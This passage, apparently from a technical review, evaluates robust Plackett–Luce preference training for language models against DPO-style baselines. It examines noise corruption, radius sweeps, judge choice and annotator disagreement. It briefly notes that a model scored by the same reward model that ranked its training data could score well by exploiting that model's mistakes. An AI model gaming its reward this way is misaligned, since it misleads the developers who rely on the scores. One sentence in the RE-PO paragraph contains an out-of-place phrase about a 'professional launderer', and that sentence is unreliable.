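Wu and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, although an offline model took only about an hour to train on eight graphics cards. The accuracy figures in their 0.6B sweeps are all multiples of 1/300, which implies a test set of 300 prompts. Kendall's τ for a random order of four responses has a standard deviation of 0.49, so an average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03. Testing two methods on the same prompts cancels part of that error, but not the variation between training runs.

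The paper reports some settings twice, with different results. With clean rankings and $\rho = 0.10$, the 0.6B model scores 0.284 in the main table and 0.261 in a sweep. The 0.023 gap may come from retraining or from different test prompts, and it is larger than most of the gains from robustness.

The best evidence for a real effect is its consistency across models. Wu and colleagues also tested two models from the older Qwen2.5 family, though they give no results for the larger one with all rankings corrupted:

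| Model | Training rankings | DPO | Plain Plackett–Luce | Robust, $\rho = 0.05$ | Robust, $\rho = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Clean | 0.239 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| 0.5B | Near-tie, 40% | 0.206 | 0.225 | 0.266 | 0.235 |
| 0.5B | Near-tie, all | 0.209 | 0.236 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| 0.5B | Top-rank, 40% | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.232 | 0.219 |
| 0.5B | Top-rank, all | −0.016 | 0.051 | 0.082 | 0.079 |
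| 7B | Clean | 0.333 | 0.390 | 0.380 | 0.376 |
| 7B | Near-tie, 40% | 0.365 | 0.368 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| 7B | Top-rank, 40% | 0.138 | 0.341 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

Oddly, DPO on the 7B model did better with 40 per cent of the rankings corrupted by near-tie swaps than with clean ones. But across all four models, the robust loss with $\rho = 0.05$ beat plain Plackett–Luce in all 14 corrupted conditions and lost in all four clean ones. If each corrupted condition were an independent, even contest, 14 straight wins would happen about once in 16,000 attempts. The conditions share data and test prompts, so the evidence is weaker than that, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With $\rho = 0.10$, the robust loss won only 5 of the 14.

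Without the tests in which every top rank was wrong, the average gain at $\rho = 0.05$ was 0.013, compared with an average loss of 0.010 on clean rankings. A developer who cannot tell whether a dataset is clean or moderately corrupted therefore has little to gain or lose by using the method. It is more worth using if the developer suspects that many rankings have the wrong response on top.

### How much robustness is too much

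The sweeps cover the whole range of the radius, starting from plain Plackett–Luce at $\rho = 0$:

| $\rho$ | Qwen3-0.6B, clean | Qwen3-0.6B, near-tie 40% | Qwen2.5-0.5B, top-rank 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.268 | 0.203 |
| 0.05 | 0.282 | 0.274 | 0.226 |
| 0.10 | 0.261 | 0.264 | 0.206 |
| 0.15 | 0.269 | 0.256 | 0.219 |
| 0.20 | 0.268 | 0.247 | 0.184 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.139 |
| 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
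| 0.70 | 0.043 | 0.033 | −0.036 |
| 1.00 | −0.054 | −0.053 | −0.034 |

The useful range of the radius is narrow. The best radius was 0.05 in both corrupted columns, even though 40 per cent of the rankings were wrong. At 0.30, the robust loss did clearly worse than the plain loss in every column.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that developers must tune the radius. The researchers could judge each value against uncorrupted rankings, but a developer with doubtful labels has none. Checking a few hundred lists by hand might provide some, but the standard error would be about 0.03, making it hard to distinguish a radius of 0.05 from one of 0.10.

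### The choice of pairwise rivals

Wu and colleagues wrote their own versions of total-variation DPO and KLDPO. They chose the settings for both on the 0.6B model with 40 per cent near-tie corruption, then used the same settings in every other test.

Very mild reweighting worked best in the search. KLDPO's score rose from 0.206 at a temperature of 0.05 to 0.267 at 1, the highest temperature tried. KLDPO approaches DPO as the temperature rises, and DPO scored 0.266 in the same condition, so reweighting gave little benefit. Total-variation DPO scored 0.270 at a radius of 0.1 but only 0.119 at 0.8, although Mandal and colleagues had reported some of their best results on other benchmarks at that radius.

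Both methods guard against distribution shift rather than corrupted rankings. They give extra weight to high-loss examples, which makes results worse when those examples are mislabelled. Their negative scores in the hardest 8B test are consistent with this known weakness, and do not show that listwise robustness is better than pairwise robustness in general.

Dr. DPO, rDPO and ROPO would have been better baselines, since they were designed to handle wrong labels. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) found large differences among such methods. Their method uses a pair's margin to estimate whether the pair is correctly labelled, reversed or close to a tie. It then mixes the ordinary DPO loss, the loss for the opposite label and a penalty on large margins in either direction.

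They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on pairs with randomly flipped labels and compared its answers on the Vicuna question set with those of a DPO model trained without added flips. The table gives win rates in per cent:

| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

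The set has only 80 questions, which may be why two methods improved when the flip rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent. But at a flip rate of 30 per cent, ROPO leads the two weaker methods by over 20 points, so the result of comparing pairwise with listwise methods could easily depend on which pairwise method is used.

The ranking of methods also depends on the dataset. When Cho and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback without added flips, ROPO had the second-highest average win rate among six robust methods, at 59.6 per cent. Across four datasets, it came last, at 46.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues used only UltraFeedback for offline training, so their ranking may not hold on other datasets.

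### When the model writes the lists

In the online tests, the current model wrote either two or four responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, ranked them. With two responses and $\rho = 0$, the method is SAIL, the online pairwise method described earlier.

Wu and colleagues measured how often the same reward model preferred the trained model's response to that of the starting model. They also asked GPT-4 to compare the trained model's response with the preferred one in the dataset. The table gives both results in per cent, with GPT-4's ties in the last column counted in the model's favour:

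| Responses and radius | 0.6B: reward model | 0.6B: GPT-4 | 8B: reward model | 8B: GPT-4 | 8B: GPT-4, wins and ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 5.9 | 50.0 | 24.6 | 42.6 |
| Two, $\rho = 0$ | 61.7 | 7.8 | 67.2 | 25.0 | 43.8 |
| Two, $\rho = 0.02$ | 62.9 | 10.2 | 66.0 | 25.0 | 47.5 |
| Two, $\rho = 0.05$ | 56.2 | 7.1 | 69.5 | 27.7 | 48.8 |
| Four, $\rho = 0$ | 61.7 | 5.9 | 65.6 | 23.8 | 45.9 |
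| Four, $\rho = 0.02$ | 64.1 | 10.5 | 65.2 | 24.2 | 46.1 |
| Four, $\rho = 0.05$ | 61.7 | 9.4 | 71.9 | 28.9 | 48.0 |
| Four, $\rho = 0.10$ | not reported | not reported | 68.4 | 25.8 | 46.5 |

Without robust optimisation, models trained on rankings of four responses did not reliably beat models trained on pairs. GPT-4 preferred the four-response models no more often than the untrained ones, although the 8B model gained some ties. Wu and colleagues suggest that the reward model makes more mistakes when ranking four responses because it has to make finer distinctions.

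Another possible reason is that four responses from one model may be too similar to teach it much. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets on relevant prompts contained a response that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four deliberately different responses at once raised the share to 60 per cent. The study concerns values rather than quality, but the same prompting method would be easy to try in online preference training.

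With four responses, a robustness radius of 0.05 raised the reward model's preference for the 8B model's responses from 65.6 to 71.9 per cent, and GPT-4's preference from 23.8 to 28.9 per cent. With two responses, the same radius raised them from 67.2 to 69.5 and from 25.0 to 27.7 per cent. At that radius, going from two responses to four added only 2.4 points by the reward model and 1.2 by GPT-4, and slightly reduced the share of wins and ties. Similarly, the 0.6B model at $\rho = 0.02$ achieved most of its gain over SAIL with two responses.

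The 8B model with four responses earned more reward at $\rho = 0.05$ than the non-robust version did. So unlike Li and colleagues' robust version of SAIL, it did not reduce its worst-case loss by learning almost nothing. Its agreement with the reward model's rankings also improved steadily as the radius $\rho$ grew, with Kendall's τ rising from 0.218 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.265 at $\rho = 0.10$.

The win rates are less regular. For the 8B model, a radius of 0.02 slightly lowered the win rate judged by the reward model, 0.05 raised it, and with four responses 0.10 lost about half of the gain. The reported percentages correspond to counts out of 256 prompts, so the headline gains are 184 wins instead of 168 as judged by the reward model, and 74 instead of 61 as judged by GPT-4. If the samples were independent, each difference would have a standard error of about 4 points, and both gains would be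 smaller than two standard errors. Picking the best of several radii after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate its advantage.

The judges also have weaknesses. The reward model that ranked the training responses also scored the final ones, so a model could score well by learning that reward model's mistakes. GPT-4 provides an outside check, but it dates from 2023, and models such as GPT-4 also chose the preferred responses in UltraFeedback.

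The choice of judge can considerably change the apparent size of an improvement, even when the top two methods keep their order. In Cho and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B on the Vicuna questions, PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO was 76.9 per cent when a reward model judged the answers and 61.3 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. ROPO's win rate was 71.9 per cent with the reward model and 55.0 per cent with Claude. Among the five methods that both judges compared, PLC-DPO came first and ROPO second each time.

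### Rankings on which people disagree

No one appears to have published an independent replication of Wu and colleagues' experiments, or a test of robust Plackett–Luce on rankings from human annotators who disagree. The offline corruptions in those experiments are synthetic, and even the "clean" rankings come from AI scores. Human labellers may make systematic mistakes that neither corruption reproduces, such as favouring long answers in every list.

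The nearest tests concern pairs. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, used MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged the same responses. Their method estimates each annotator's reliability $r$, the probability that a label from that person is correct. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of $p$, the method's confidence in the label is

$$w = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)(1-r)}.$$

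It trains on the recorded label with weight $w$ and on the opposite label with weight $1-w$. If an annotator is right 90 per cent of the time but the model gives one of their labels a probability of only 10 per cent, $w$ is 0.5 and training pushes the margin towards zero. Cao and colleagues report clear gains on MultiPref. However, the method assumes that every pair has one correct answer, so it may treat a professional launderer with different standards as an unreliable annotator.

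Cho and colleagues used MultiPref to test whether PLC-DPO detects disagreement between annotators. The average weight on its "tie" state was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where they were divided and 0.100 where most called the pair a tie. The weight rose as expected, but only slightly. Even in the last group, the method put about 90 per cent of the weight on one or other response being better.

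For lists, Zhang and colleagues have already released a suitable dataset, Community Alignment. Its annotators came from five countries, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses. A researcher could train a model on one person's judgement of each set and test it against everyone else's. If the annotators gave only a favourite rather than a full ranking, the researcher could still test the first Plackett–Luce choice, where the robust loss showed its largest gains under synthetic corruption.
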